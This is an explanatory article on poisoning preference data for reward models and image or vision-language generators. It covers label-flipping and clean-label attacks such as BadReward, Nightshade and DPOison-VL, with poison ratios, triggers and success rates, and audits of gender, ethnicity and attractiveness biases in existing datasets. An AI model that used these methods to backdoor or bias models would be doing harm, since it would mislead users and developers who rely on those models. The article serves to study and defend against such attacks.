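| Wu and colleagues (label flipping) | 0.3% | promote or demote chosen answers | reward model | nearly 100% success in the scores |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 0.5% | harmful behaviour after a trigger | DPO | enough to produce it |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 4% or more | harmful behaviour after a trigger | RLHF with PPO | the minimum they report |
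| Wu and colleagues (BenchDoor) | 10% | negative views of AI in answers about AI | DPO | 30% and 7% of new answers |

The number of false labels needed depends largely on how narrow the target is. An attacker who wants to raise the scores of a few known outputs can use every flipped label on pairs that resemble them. The BenchDoor attack had to change open-ended answers to new prompts about a broad subject, so the effect of each poisoned pair had to generalise much further.

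A trigger can reduce the number of false labels an attack needs. If the trigger is a rare phrase that appears in no honest prompt, no honest pair directly contradicts the false ones, and the attacker starts with close to 100% of the relevant data. With a common subject such as AI, honest pairs may counteract the false ones. However, a rare phrase is easier to spot and has no effect until someone types it.

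The learning algorithm also affects how many false labels it takes, but studies don't rank the algorithms consistently. DPO looks easy to poison in the experiments of Pathmanathan and colleagues, fairly hard to poison in BenchDoor, and relatively resistant in the theorem of Nika and colleagues. The percentages are for standard training, and methods designed to tolerate false labels could raise the percentage needed.

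The largest difference may be in what the researchers measured. A shift in the reward model's scores is only the first step of an attack, because a generator still has to learn from those scores and produce the behaviour on new prompts. Wu and colleagues found a significant effect on language models tuned with their poisoned reward models, so the damage can reach the generator. But BenchDoor shows that a model can learn a preference and seldom act on it.

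The low estimates are more relevant to someone using a reward model to filter images or pick the best of several candidates, because a change in the scores immediately changes which images get through. But these experiments used text, game screens and simulated movement, not the image reward models described earlier. They also assume that the attacker can write false labels, which an attacker with carefully crafted images may not need to do.

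## Can an image reward model be poisoned when every label is honest?

In experiments, an image reward model can be poisoned even when every label is honest. An attacker can alter an image so that it looks ordinary to people but the model's encoder gives it the features of something else, and then let honest annotators choose it. BadReward, the attack by Duan and colleagues, works this way. In the first version of their study, posted in June 2025, the attack raised the share of generated old people who wore glasses from 11% to between 73% and 83%, using poisoned pictures designed to look ordinary. The attacker needs a good guess about the encoder and a way to put images in front of annotators, and either may be hard to get.

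### How an honest vote can reward a hidden concept

Pictures that look quite different to people can have nearly the same features in an encoder. Feature collision exploits this by slightly changing an ordinary picture until its features lie close to those of a picture showing the concept the attacker wants to promote. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the technique for image classifiers.

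Suppose an attacker wants a generator to draw bald CEOs. An annotator sees two pictures for the prompt "a photo of a CEO", both of men with full heads of hair, and honestly picks the sharper one. But the attacker has altered the sharper picture so that its features resemble those of a bald man. If the reward is linear in the features ψ, training on this pair moves the weights in the direction

ψ(chosen) − ψ(rejected)

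Let e be the small difference between the altered picture's features and those of a real bald man. Training then moves the weights in almost the same direction as if the annotator had picked the bald man, with an error of only e. The reward model also gives the two pictures similar scores, which differ by at most the length of e times the length of the weight vector. If those lengths are 0.1 and 2, the scores differ by at most 0.2.

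The annotator's vote therefore works almost like a false label in favour of baldness, and the earlier arithmetic for added pairs roughly applies. The model also learns from this pair that sharp pictures are better, which is true, but it can learn that from thousands of other pairs, few of which have anything to do with CEOs' hair.

The reward model can tie the concept to a trigger only if it combines the prompt with the image. In the first version of BadReward, a small network did this on top of a frozen CLIP encoder, whose parameters did not change during training.

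### Writing the labels or only submitting the pictures

Duan and colleagues tested BadReward with and without control of the labels. An attacker who writes the labels can mark a picture as chosen even if it openly shows the concept. An attacker who only submits pictures and prompts has to give honest annotators an ordinary reason to choose the altered picture. In the first version, the team generated the competing picture at lower quality so that annotators would be more likely to reject it.

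That version compared the two attackers on one goal, making old people wear glasses, with SD Turbo as the generator. The attacker who wrote the labels succeeded in 92% to 100% of pictures, depending on which model had generated the poisoned images. The attacker who altered pictures instead succeeded in 73% to 83%, so the attack worked less often without control of the labels but still worked in most pictures. However, the first version assumed that annotators would choose as the attacker intended, and the comparison only holds if they do.

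Other results from the first version were uneven. With 3% poison in a dataset of 13,000 pairs, the attacker who wrote the labels raised the share of traffic accident images with blood on the ground from 7% to 86% in one setup and from 3% to 17% in another. In the second setup, the share was 6% on newly written prompts containing the same trigger. Sometimes 1% poison worked better than 3%, which suggests that chance had a considerable effect on the results, and the team reported no error bars.

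The trigger was also imprecise, so a user who never types the attacker's exact words may still get the images the attacker intended. Replacing "old" with "elderly", or "attractive" with "beautiful", lowered the attack's success rate by 7 to 22 percentage points but left it at least 3.8 times the clean model's rate.

### What happened to the pictures

In the current, larger version of the study, Duan and colleagues added roughly 900 poisoned pairs to 44,900 clean ones, a poison ratio of 2%. They tuned two open image generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, using DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a form of RLHF that generates several images for each prompt, scores them, and makes those with above-average scores more likely.

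They tested six pairs of trigger and concept, including "attractive lady" with black skin and "CEO" with baldness, and used three measures:

- The reward offset degree measures how far the reward model's scores lean towards the concept.
- The reward control rate is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the image with the concept the higher score.
- The concept appearance rate is the share of generated images that show the concept when the prompt contains the trigger.

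A reward model that favoured the concept very slightly in every pair would have a control rate of 100% and an offset close to zero. Neither number would tell a developer how many pictures had changed, which is what the appearance rate measures. For "attractive lady" and black skin, it rose steeply:

| Generator | Before the attack | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 2.34% | 87.50% | 52.38% |
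| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1.56% | 87.50% | 67.58% |

These figures are strong evidence that a planted preference can change what a model produces. BenchDoor left this in doubt, because its language model learned a planted preference but seldom showed it in its output. Here the preference appeared in most of the pictures. The tasks differ, though, since a picture of a person has to show some skin colour, while a chatbot can answer a question about AI without giving an opinion of it.

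The "before" column shows that, without any attack, the two generators gave the "attractive lady" dark skin in about one in 50 pictures. A clean ImageReward model also preferred the dark-skinned image in only about 35% of pairs. That alone doesn't prove a bias about skin, because the two images in a pair may also have differed in other ways, but the attack still had to overcome a lean in the opposite direction. An attacker who wanted only light-skinned women would have had to change almost nothing, and a developer would find a rise from 98% to 100% much harder to notice.

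### Why the anime cat failed

The attack failed for one of the six goals, which used "anime cat" as its trigger. Duan and colleagues explain that online training learns from images the generator produces during training, so it reinforces only what the generator already samples. Even a very high score for a concept has no effect if the generator never produces that concept.

Suppose GRPO draws 16 images for each prompt. If 2.34% of a generator's images show the concept, about 32% of these groups contain at least one example, and training can start to favour the concept. If only one image in 10,000 shows it, the share of groups drops to about 0.16%. The formula for the ideal tuned generator has the same consequence. It multiplies each output's starting probability, so an output that starts at zero probability stays at zero.

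The first version had already required that the clean generator sometimes produce a concept before it could be chosen as a target. BadReward is therefore better suited to exaggerating things a generator already draws, such as dark skin, baldness or glasses, than to teaching it something new. This limit offers little protection against bias, because generators already vary demographic attributes.

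Tuning can also overshoot the attacker's goal. In the first version, one attack aimed at glasses began to produce comic-book pictures after 600 training steps, and another aimed at blood produced far too much blood. Side effects like these might alert a developer before they release the generator.

### Would annotators notice?

The current version includes a blind study of the step that the first version assumed. People chose the altered image 91.67% of the time and flagged 0.83% of the altered images as suspicious. The study was small. Those percentages are consistent with 110 and 1 out of 120 judgements, and a sample that size couldn't rule out a true flagging rate of 4%. At that rate, annotators would flag about 36 of 900 poisoned images, which might be enough to start an investigation if somebody collected the flags.

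In the first version of their paper, Duan and colleagues reported similarity scores that correspond to a typical change of about 10 to 15 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, although they called the changes to the pictures imperceptible. Changes of that size can show up as faint texture in smooth areas such as skin or sky. Annotators working quickly through many pairs may mistake this texture for an ordinary flaw of generated images, and they have no clean original to compare it with.

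### What the attacker has to know and reach

The first version says that the attacker knows nothing about the reward model, but the team altered the images using CLIP and then attacked a reward model built on CLIP. An attacker could reasonably guess that an image reward model uses CLIP, since many do, but the guess would be wrong for ImageReward and HPSv3. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker has the victim's own network, and treats differences between feature extractors as a problem for the attacker.

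Whether the developer also trains the encoder may matter just as much. Shafahi and colleagues first attacked a classifier that told dogs from fish, in which only the last layer was trained. In all 1,099 trials, a single altered training image made the classifier mislabel a chosen test picture. The attack was easier because the layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could memorise every one of them. When they trained all the layers of a different network, one image no longer worked, because the early layers adapted until the altered image had the features of what it appeared to show. They then needed about 50 altered images, each also blended with a faint copy of the target, and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

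BadReward's first version kept CLIP frozen, which makes the attack easier. Kirstain and colleagues trained CLIP itself when they made PickScore. Nine hundred poisoned pairs are many more than 50 images, so the attack may still work when the encoder is trained, but the success rates for a frozen encoder may not carry over.

The attacker also has to get altered pictures in front of honest annotators, and BadReward assumes they can. Many preference datasets offer no obvious way to do this. Pick-a-Pic's visitors, for example, could not supply images. Someone who uploads a finished dataset can write the labels too, so they need labels that look honest only to pass an inspection or a second round of annotation. The most exposed developers are those who buy or collect images from outsiders and then pay for careful labelling because they believe the risk is in the labels.

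If an AI judge replaced the annotators, the outcome would probably depend on the judge's encoder. A judge whose encoder resembled the reward model's might respond to the hidden concept instead of the visible picture, and so reject the altered image or choose it for a reason no person would give. A judge with a very different encoder would probably agree with people more often, so its labels would poison the reward model just as theirs do.

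### Poisoning the captions instead

An attacker can also poison an image generator earlier, through the captioned images it is first trained on. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) used fewer than 100 altered images to control what SDXL drew for a chosen prompt. With 50, SDXL was highly likely to draw a cow when asked for a car. They proposed the method to help artists and publishers deter companies from scraping their work without permission.

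Shan and colleagues attribute this partly to rarity, which also made 900 pairs powerful in the car example. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned images, the word "fantasy" appears in only 0.04% of captions. That is still 240,000 images, so rarity can't be the whole reason 100 altered images can outweigh them. Shan and colleagues add that ordinary images of a concept vary so much in content and caption that their effects on training partly cancel out, while the attacker can make every altered image push training in the same direction.

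Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, generated 400 pictures of, for example, dark-skinned doctors reading, with captions that mentioned the doctor and the reading but not the skin colour. After fine-tuning on these and some clean images, Stable Diffusion 2 drew a dark-skinned doctor in 80.8% of pictures whose prompts contained both words, up from 18.2%. The poison cost less than $18 to produce. Every caption was accurate, so a check for wrong captions would have found nothing. Unlike feature collision, which is meant to remove visible clues, this attack didn't hide anything in the features, so a person who looked through the pictures might still have noticed that all the reading doctors had dark skin.

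Duan and colleagues argue that poisoning the preference data is more durable, because RLHF comes last and can undo what an attacker did earlier. Results from Naseh and colleagues partly support this. When they tuned their poisoned generators again on 5,000 to 50,000 clean captioned images, the bias shrank as the number of images grew, though it stayed above the clean model's level. But if a developer keeps training after RLHF, that training could weaken the effects of BadReward too. A clearer advantage for the attacker is that a poisoned reward model can affect every generator a developer tunes with it, while poisoned captions affect only the generator that learns from them and its later versions.

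### Honest labels in models that answer questions about images

Jian and Yang (October 2026) report in *DPOison-VL* that vision-language models can also be poisoned with honest labels. In their setting, each preference pair consists of two written answers to a prompt that includes an image, and the developer tunes the model with DPO.

In one task, the attacker wants the model to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. Each poisoned pair contains a photograph of Biden, a question asking who he is, and two answers, with "Biden" correctly marked as better than "Trump". The attacker changes only the pixels, by at most 8 levels out of 255, so that a training step on the pair also makes the model more likely to answer "Biden" when shown Trump. Unlike feature collision, which matches the features of two images, this method matches the effect on training.

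Jian and Yang give a condition for how much poison is enough. Let c be the average amount by which a clean pair pushes the model towards the wrong answer, p the same for a poisoned pair, and k the average push at which the model is guaranteed to switch. If k is larger than c and smaller than p, the guarantee holds when the number of poisoned pairs per clean pair exceeds

(k − c) / (p − k)

Suppose clean pairs push neither way and k is 1. If p is 51, the attacker needs just over 2 poisoned pairs for every 100 clean ones. If p is 26, the attacker needs 4. The guarantee assumes simpler training than developers use, but it shows why carefully made images can keep the ratio of poisoned to clean pairs low.

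The experiments mixed the poison with 12,283 clean pairs. For Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, the share of new, unaltered test images that drew the attacker's answer was as follows:

| What the attacker did | Trump as Biden (2% poison) | Red car as blue (5%) | Red traffic light as green (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images, honest labels | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Reversed labels, unaltered images | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |
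| Feature collision, honest labels | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Random noise, honest labels | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Altered images with honest labels poisoned the model about as well as reversed labels did, so verifying every label would have given a developer almost no protection. The poisoned model still answered correctly on 86% to 98% of pictures of Biden, blue cars and green lights. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was no safer, and the attack succeeded on it 86.0% of the time in the car task.

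Feature collision mostly failed here. Jian and Yang suggest that written answers carry finer distinctions than the class labels for which Shafahi and colleagues designed the technique. This result is compatible with BadReward's success, because BadReward only has to fool a small scoring network, while DPOison-VL has to change what a whole language model writes. But BadReward's success doesn't show that collisions would work equally well against a reward model built on a large vision-language model, such as HPSv3.

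DPOison-VL also requires more knowledge than BadReward, since the attacker needs the full starting model, not just its encoder. That is realistic when a developer tunes a model that anyone can download. When Jian and Yang reused images made for Qwen3-VL-2B against three other models, the traffic-light attack succeeded 41% to 59% of the time and the other two attacks succeeded 12.5% to 20.5% of the time. The same pairs with unaltered images produced the wrong answer at most 0.5% of the time, so an attacker who guesses the wrong model can still succeed some of the time.

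## How does the choice of prompts and pairs build in a bias?

A preference pair can bias a reward model even if the annotator is honest and nobody has altered the images. The prompt determines what counts as a good answer, and the model can learn only from differences between the two images. Anyone who writes the prompts or chooses which images to compare can therefore influence what the model learns from the labels, either deliberately or through carelessness.

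### What the prompt leaves open

Suppose an annotator compares a picture of a woman baking with one of a man baking and chooses the woman. If the prompt was "a woman baking", the reward model learns to follow prompts. If it was "a person baking", both pictures fit, and the reward model learns that bakers should be women. A generator tuned with it will then draw more women for users who never mentioned gender.

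A user's click may reflect details that the prompt leaves out. Kirstain and colleagues point out that Pick-a-Pic's users started with an idea for an image, and that their prompts may lack details. Someone who wanted a picture of their grandmother might type "a person baking" and click on the image of a woman because it fits the idea. The dataset records the prompt but not the idea behind it, so the reward model learns from this choice to prefer women whenever a prompt asks for a person baking.

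What a reward model learns from one prompt also spills over to similar prompts. PickScore multiplies the features of the prompt by the features of the image. In a simplified version, t(x) stands for the prompt's features, ψ(y) for the image's features, and W for a matrix that training adjusts:

r(x, y) = t(x)ᵀ W ψ(y)

A training step on a pair of images with prompt x also changes the gap between their scores under another prompt x′, in proportion to the overlap t(x)·t(x′) between the two prompts' feature vectors. For example, one image might show a woman baking and the other a man. If both vectors have length 1 and their overlap is 0.8, a step that raises the woman's score relative to the man's by 0.10 under "a woman baking" also raises it by 0.08 under "a person baking". Training on pairs for "a man baking" has the opposite effect. If many more prompts name women than men, the two effects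 don't cancel, and the reward model can learn to favor images of women when the prompt doesn't specify gender, even though every annotator followed the prompt.

Sexual prompts in preference data may make the tuned model produce more sexual images. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that tuning with PickScore produced more "not safe for work" images than tuning with HPSv2, even for innocent prompts. It attributes this to the many sexual prompts in Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's training data. The two reward models' datasets also differ in their annotators and image generators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts.

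Innocent prompts can do the same damage directly. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, the study behind Concept2Concept, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) examined the chosen images in ten random samples of 1,000 rows from Pick-a-Pic. Some were nude or sexualised even though their prompts, such as "Japanese redhead woman", didn't ask for that. Pick-a-Pic's filter searched the prompts for forbidden phrases, so it could not catch these cases. The audit is weaker evidence of what a reward model learns from these images because it left out the rejected ones, and a pair whose images are equally revealing gives no reward for nudity.

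### Differences between the two images

An attribute shared by both images cancels out of the reward gap, at least if its effect simply adds to the effects of other attributes. Suppose a generator draws a woman for 3% of "CEO" prompts. In 1,000 pairs of its images, only about 58 will show one man and one woman, and those are the only CEO pairs that directly train the reward model on gender. If the labels on those pairs were evenly split between favoring the man and favoring the woman, an attacker could create a reward gap of about 2.9 between the genders by flipping 26 labels.

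An attribute that usually differs along with quality causes the opposite problem. Wu and colleagues built HPDv2 by comparing images from different generators, which gives annotators clear differences in quality to judge. But suppose the sharper of two generators draws men 90% of the time and the blurrier one 50%. When a pair shows one man and one woman, the man is in the sharper image nine times out of ten. If annotators choose the sharper image 80% of the time and don't care about gender, the image of the man still wins 74% of these pairs. A reward model that measures sharpness well can attribute those wins to sharpness, but one whose encoder misses it would learn a reward gap of 1.05 in favour of men.

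The same problem can arise when one of the two images is a real photograph. HPDv2 included such comparisons, and HPDv3 added photographs of higher quality. Ma and colleagues kept only photographs with the top 10% of aesthetic scores in each category, using a scoring model they had retrained because the public version strongly favoured oil paintings. A vision-language model then described each photograph, and image generators produced competing images from the description. If the description leaves out a person's gender or age and annotators usually prefer the photograph, the genders and ages shown in highly rated photographs become the default.

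Annotators can also mistake an uncontrolled attribute for quality. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports a study in which 47 people ranked sets of four faces. Participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. The researchers compared the rankings of those two to hold image quality roughly constant. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions asked about "image fidelity/quality". The effect was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). The same people supplied the rankings and the attractiveness ratings, so one judgement may have influenced the other.

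The effect was large enough to matter in a ranking of generators. Mannering and colleagues used these choices to simulate a leaderboard comparing attractive generated faces with less attractive real ones. The generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons, or a reward gap of 0.71. When the real faces were more attractive, they finished only 12 points ahead, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller.

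### Prompts that are too common or missing

The prompts in open datasets come largely from people who already use image generators, so they reflect those people's interests. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that a few categories dominated its 52,057 usable prompts, and warns that preferences learned from them could be biased. The team used GPT-4 to write more prompts for the categories that had few, which evened out the distribution and brought the total to 66,389. Ma and colleagues instead matched the shares of 12 categories to those in JourneyDB, a large collection of user prompts.

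Balancing the categories gives rare subjects more weight than users give them, while matching the prompts to user demand preserves users' priorities, along with any skew in who those users are. Neither method controls who appears in the images within a category, so a dataset can have the right share of prompts about characters and still include almost no images of old women in its comparisons.

Prompts that are repeated across many pairs have far more influence than others. Ma and colleagues found that HPDv2, Pick-a-Pic and ImageRewardDB often have more than 100 images for a single prompt, whereas HPDv3 has at most 50. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of images, so 100 images can form 4,950 pairs and 50 can form only 1,225.

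Other subjects are missing. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) looked for 42 common actions, such as baking and reading, and found usable pairs for 29 of them in HPDv2 and 19 in Pick-a-Pic. For the rest, the reward model has to rely on its encoder and on similar prompts, and a few added pairs could easily dominate what it learns about them.

A developer can search the prompts for words that name groups and count the results. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes such a count for 1,000 prompts that the team had paired with images for safety ratings. But the prompts that name no group set the defaults for who appears in an image, and a developer has to look at the images to check those.

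### Nearly three million pairs that differ in gender

Cai and colleagues tested how far a developer can steer gender through the prompts, pairs and labels together. They used FLUX, an open image generator, to make 100 images of men and 100 of women for each of 294 combinations of 42 actions and seven ethnic groups. Pairing every image of a man with every image of a woman gave 10,000 pairs per combination, or 2.94 million in total.

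The two images in each pair matched in action and ethnicity but differed in gender. FLUX generated them from prompts that named the gender, but the prompts in the preference pairs said only "person", as in "an East Asian person is baking". The chosen image always showed the man in one version of the dataset and the woman in the other. Both versions also included 537,660 ordinary HPDv2 pairs without faces, which gave the reward model no information about gender.

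The team trained CLIP on each version, which produced a man-preferred and a woman-preferred reward model. They then used each reward model to tune a video generator for 200 steps. The generator was a faster model distilled from VideoCrafter2.

They measured the results with a gender score that is positive when men come out ahead. It has one formula for reward models and another for videos. For a reward model, they rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and calculated, for prompts that name no gender,

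average score of men − average score of women

If the rescaling covers equal numbers of men and women and nobody else, this cannot exceed 2. For videos, the score runs from −1 to 1:

(videos showing men − videos showing women) / (videos showing either)

Three vision-language models classified 16 frames of each video and settled its label by majority vote. Averaged over all actions and ethnic groups, the scores were as follows:

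| Stage | Reward model's score | Video generator's score | Share of videos showing men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before (CLIP; untuned generator) | −0.07 | +0.80 | 90% |
| Man-preferred | +1.53 | +0.96 | 98% |
| Woman-preferred | −0.74 | +0.31 | 65% |

These results show that a gender preference built into a dataset's design can pass through the reward model into finished videos. They don't show how few slanted pairs would be enough, because about 85% of all the pairs had the slanted label, including every pair from which the model could learn about gender. When labels are unanimous, the Bradley–Terry loss has no minimum, because a wider score gap always lowers it a little further. The final score therefore depends partly on when training stops. In the earlier car example, honestly labeled pairs about the two brands limited the gap, but this dataset had no such pairs about gender.

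The data is also less varied than the huge number of pairs suggests. The slanted pairs reuse 58,800 images, each appearing 100 times. Cai and colleagues describe no separate test images, so the reward models' scores may partly reflect memorised pictures. The videos were new, but they showed the same 42 actions and seven ethnic groups, so it is unclear whether the preference would spread to other subjects.

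The man-preferred reward model moved 1.60 away from CLIP, but the woman-preferred one, trained on the reversed labels, moved only 0.67. CLIP's slight lean towards women can't explain this, since it should have helped the woman-preferred model. The effect on videos also varied across ethnic groups, although all groups were treated alike in the dataset. After tuning with the woman-preferred reward model, men appeared in about 55% of videos of East Asian people and 70% of videos of Black people.

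### Using the same method to correct a bias

Cai and colleagues present the woman-preferred reward model as a possible remedy because it cut the ratio of men to women in the videos from about 9:1 to about 2:1. They chose not to train a neutral reward model because, they argue, the video generator already favoured men and a neutral reward would reinforce that imbalance.

The formula for the ideal tuned generator supports only half of that argument. Tuning multiplies the starting odds of generating a man rather than a woman by e^(g/β), where g is the reward gap in favour of men. If g is zero, the odds stay at about nine to one, so a neutral reward preserves the imbalance but doesn't worsen it. The reward could still worsen the imbalance indirectly if the generator draws women less well, because a reward for quality would then favour its pictures of men.

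The same formula shows how strong a counter-bias has to be. With β = 1, an even split requires a gap of 2.2 in favour of women, which corresponds to labels that favour the woman in about 90% of pairs. With β = 0.5, about 75% is enough. Applying the first of these reward models, again with β = 1, to a generator that already drew men and women equally often would make it draw nine women for every man. A counter-biased reward model is therefore safe only with the generator and settings it was designed for. Cai and colleagues suggest searching for the mixture of man-preferred and woman-preferred pairs that leaves the least bias, but they tested only the two extremes.

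A counter-bias is also a choice someone makes for users, who may never learn of it. The woman-preferred dataset is indistinguishable from one an attacker might assemble. Cai and colleagues treat a score of zero as a benchmark for measurement, not as the right answer for every use, and they recommend asking affected communities what fair representation means. They also warn that the same method could exclude groups or produce propaganda.

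Leaving the generator alone is not neutral either, because its users didn't choose its default of 90% men. That default also doesn't match the video footage used to train such models. In WebVid-10M, a large collection of captioned videos, Cai and colleagues found slightly more women than men for the same actions. They suspect that the male default comes from the image generator underlying the video model.

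The objection is weaker if users can override the default by naming a gender. Cai and colleagues measured only videos generated from prompts that say "person", so it isn't clear whether the tuned generator would still show a man when asked for one. Because of the spillover between similar prompts, the woman-preferred reward model may also raise women's scores under "a man baking". Mannering and colleagues found that a learned preference for attractive faces can override a prompt that asks for an unattractive one. A developer could reduce this risk by adding pairs whose prompts name a gender and whose chosen image matches it, so that the counter-bias acts mainly when the user hasn't specified a gender.

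## Are the preference datasets in use already biased?

The preference datasets in use are probably already biased, but the evidence is much stronger for some biases than for others. In a controlled study, people ranked attractive faces higher even when asked to judge image quality, and four of the five reward models tested also favour attractive faces. HPSv2.0, which was trained on HPDv2, clearly scores images of men above images of women. Two audits of HPS contradict each other on racial bias.

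### What annotators chose

Cai and colleagues examined the recorded choices in HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic. They used a language model to find prompts that mention one of their 42 actions, and three vision-language models to label the gender and ethnicity of the people in the images. This left 28,783 choices from HPDv2 (about 4% of the dataset) and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic (about 3%).

When one image in a pair showed a man and the other a woman, the image of the man won more often for 18 of the 26 actions with usable pairs in HPDv2. In Pick-a-Pic, the image of the woman won more often for 11 of 18 actions.

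These counts are weak evidence on their own. If annotators didn't care about gender, each action would be about equally likely to lean either way. A sign test shows that chance would then produce a split at least as uneven as HPDv2's 18 of 26 about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as Pick-a-Pic's 11 of 18 about 48% of the time. The 8% assumes that the other eight HPDv2 actions all leaned towards women. If one of them was a tie, it drops to 4%. HPDv2 may well lean towards men, but chance alone would often produce the Pick-a-Pic result. The contrast between the two datasets isn't conclusive either, with a p-value of about 0.07.

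Counting actions also gives an action with five pairs the same weight as one with five thousand, and a 51% win the same weight as a 90% win. Cai and colleagues don't report excluding prompts that name a gender, so some of the men and women may have won because the prompt asked for them.

The figures for ethnicity are harder still to interpret. Cai and colleagues report a strong preference for White people, whose share was 43% in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. But they don't report how many White people were in the images on offer, and without that number the shares can't show a preference. Suppose that 43% of the chosen images show a White person, and that both images in a pair are equally likely to show one:

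| White people's share of the images on offer | Share of mixed pairs they must have won |
|---|---|
| 30% | 81% |
| 43% | 50% |
| 55% | 26% |

The 43% could therefore reflect a strong preference for White people, indifference, or a strong preference for everyone else. Southeast Asian people make up only 0.2% of the Pick-a-Pic total. This is more likely because the images rarely showed them, or because the classifiers labelled them as East Asian, than because annotators avoided them.

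Generators often produce far more White faces than an even split would. Cai and colleagues also tested two video generators without preference tuning, which showed White people in 83% and 91% of videos when the prompt said only "person". These generators didn't produce the images in HPDv2 or Pick-a-Pic, but their results show why an even split between seven groups is a poor baseline for judging what annotators preferred. It would be better to measure how often annotators chose an image of a White person over one of someone of another ethnicity.

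### Attractive faces and good pictures

An experiment can control which images people compare. In the face-ranking study by Mannering and colleagues, described earlier, 47 participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces. Two faces in each set were real photographs. Participants then rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

For each participant, the team calculated how much more attractive the higher-ranked real photograph was than the lower-ranked one, averaged over all the sets. If attractiveness had no effect, these averages would scatter around zero. They were mostly positive, with p = 0.0018 when participants were asked about "image fidelity/quality" and p = 0.0006 when they were asked about aesthetic preference. Participants also tended to rank trustworthy-looking faces higher, though the evidence was weaker. Familiarity made no significant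 difference.

This is good evidence that attractiveness is correlated with ranking, but it doesn't fully separate the subject's attractiveness from the quality of the photograph. Good lighting improves a portrait and may also make its subject look more attractive. None of the photographs was labeled "blurry" in the source dataset, but they could still differ in lighting or composition.

The simulated leaderboard gives a better idea of the size of the effect than the p-values, which don't measure it. On the leaderboard, the attractive generated faces led by about 124 Elo points overall, 117 under the quality wording and 131 under the aesthetic wording. The leads under the two wordings correspond to winning 66% and 68% of comparisons. The bias was significantly stronger under the aesthetic wording, but asking about quality instead would have removed little of it from this leaderboard.

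The simulation was also an extreme case. Its generated faces had an average attractiveness rating of 67.9, compared with 34.1 for the real ones, and few generators would have such an advantage over a competitor. In the reverse comparison, the real faces were rated 9.8 points more attractive and led by 12 Elo points. A straight line through the two results suggests that a generator would gain about 31 Elo points if its faces were ten points more attractive, but two results are weak evidence for such an estimate. The reported standard error of 0.6 Elo points covers only the random order in which the simulation replayed the votes, so it doesn't reflect that another 47 people might have produced quite different leads.

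### The same bias in reward models

To see whether reward models share this bias, Mannering and colleagues took 100 portraits from CelebA-HQ, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They used an image-editing model to strengthen or weaken 40 facial attributes one at a time, including "attractive", "young" and "bushy eyebrows". They scored the resulting 16,000 images with each reward model under the prompt "a photo of a face", then measured how closely the scores followed the strength of each edit.

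Five of the models had learned from human preferences, including MPS, the reward model trained on the multi-dimensional preference dataset described earlier. The two that had not were CLIP and LAION-Aesthetics, which scores an image without using a prompt.

| Model | Learned from preferences | Strongest correlate of its scores | Correlation with "attractive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | yes | attractive | 0.68 |
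| PickScore | yes | attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | yes | attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | yes | attractive, level with pointy nose | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | yes | narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| CLIP | no | heavy makeup (−0.33) | 0.27 or weaker |
| LAION-Aesthetics | no | blond hair (0.37) | 0.31 or weaker |

The prompt in this test specifies only a face, so even a slight preference can determine the score. More detailed captions written by a language model usually reduced the correlation with attractiveness, but they eliminated it only for ImageReward.

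The edits are a weakness of the test, because making a face more "attractive" may also make it look younger, add makeup or clean up the image. Mannering and colleagues therefore scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five preference models whose training data included real photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a dataset of faces with beauty ratings, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. This is much less than the edited images suggest, but no other labelled attribute predicted the CelebA-HQ scores as well.

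Four reward models scored an attractive face from Stable Diffusion v1.5, released in 2022, above an unattractive one from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, released in 2026, even though the attractive face had misshapen irises and odd teeth. The team chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often reward models score a flawed but attractive face higher.

ImageReward may be less affected because its annotators rated each image on specific criteria before ranking it. This explanation would fit the effect of wording in the face-ranking study. But ImageReward also differs from the other reward models in its encoder, annotators and prompts, and any of these could be the reason.

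### Men, women and occupations

Cai and colleagues also tested existing reward models for gender bias, using the FLUX images and the gender score described earlier. A positive score means that men scored higher on average, in standard deviations:

| Model | Gender score | p-value for the change from CLIP | Lowest and highest ethnic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 | – | −0.13 (East Asian), +0.03 (White) |
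| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | below 0.001 | +0.48 (East Asian), +0.73 (Black) |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 0.62 | −0.30 (East Asian), +0.03 (Black) |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.35 (Latino), +0.15 (Indian) |

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.60 means that a randomly chosen image of a man scores higher than a randomly chosen image of a woman about 67% of the time. The shift from CLIP to HPSv2.0 was also consistent across the 42 actions, with an average 1.59 times as large as its spread from one action to another. This pattern is far clearer than the 18 of 26 actions in the underlying dataset.

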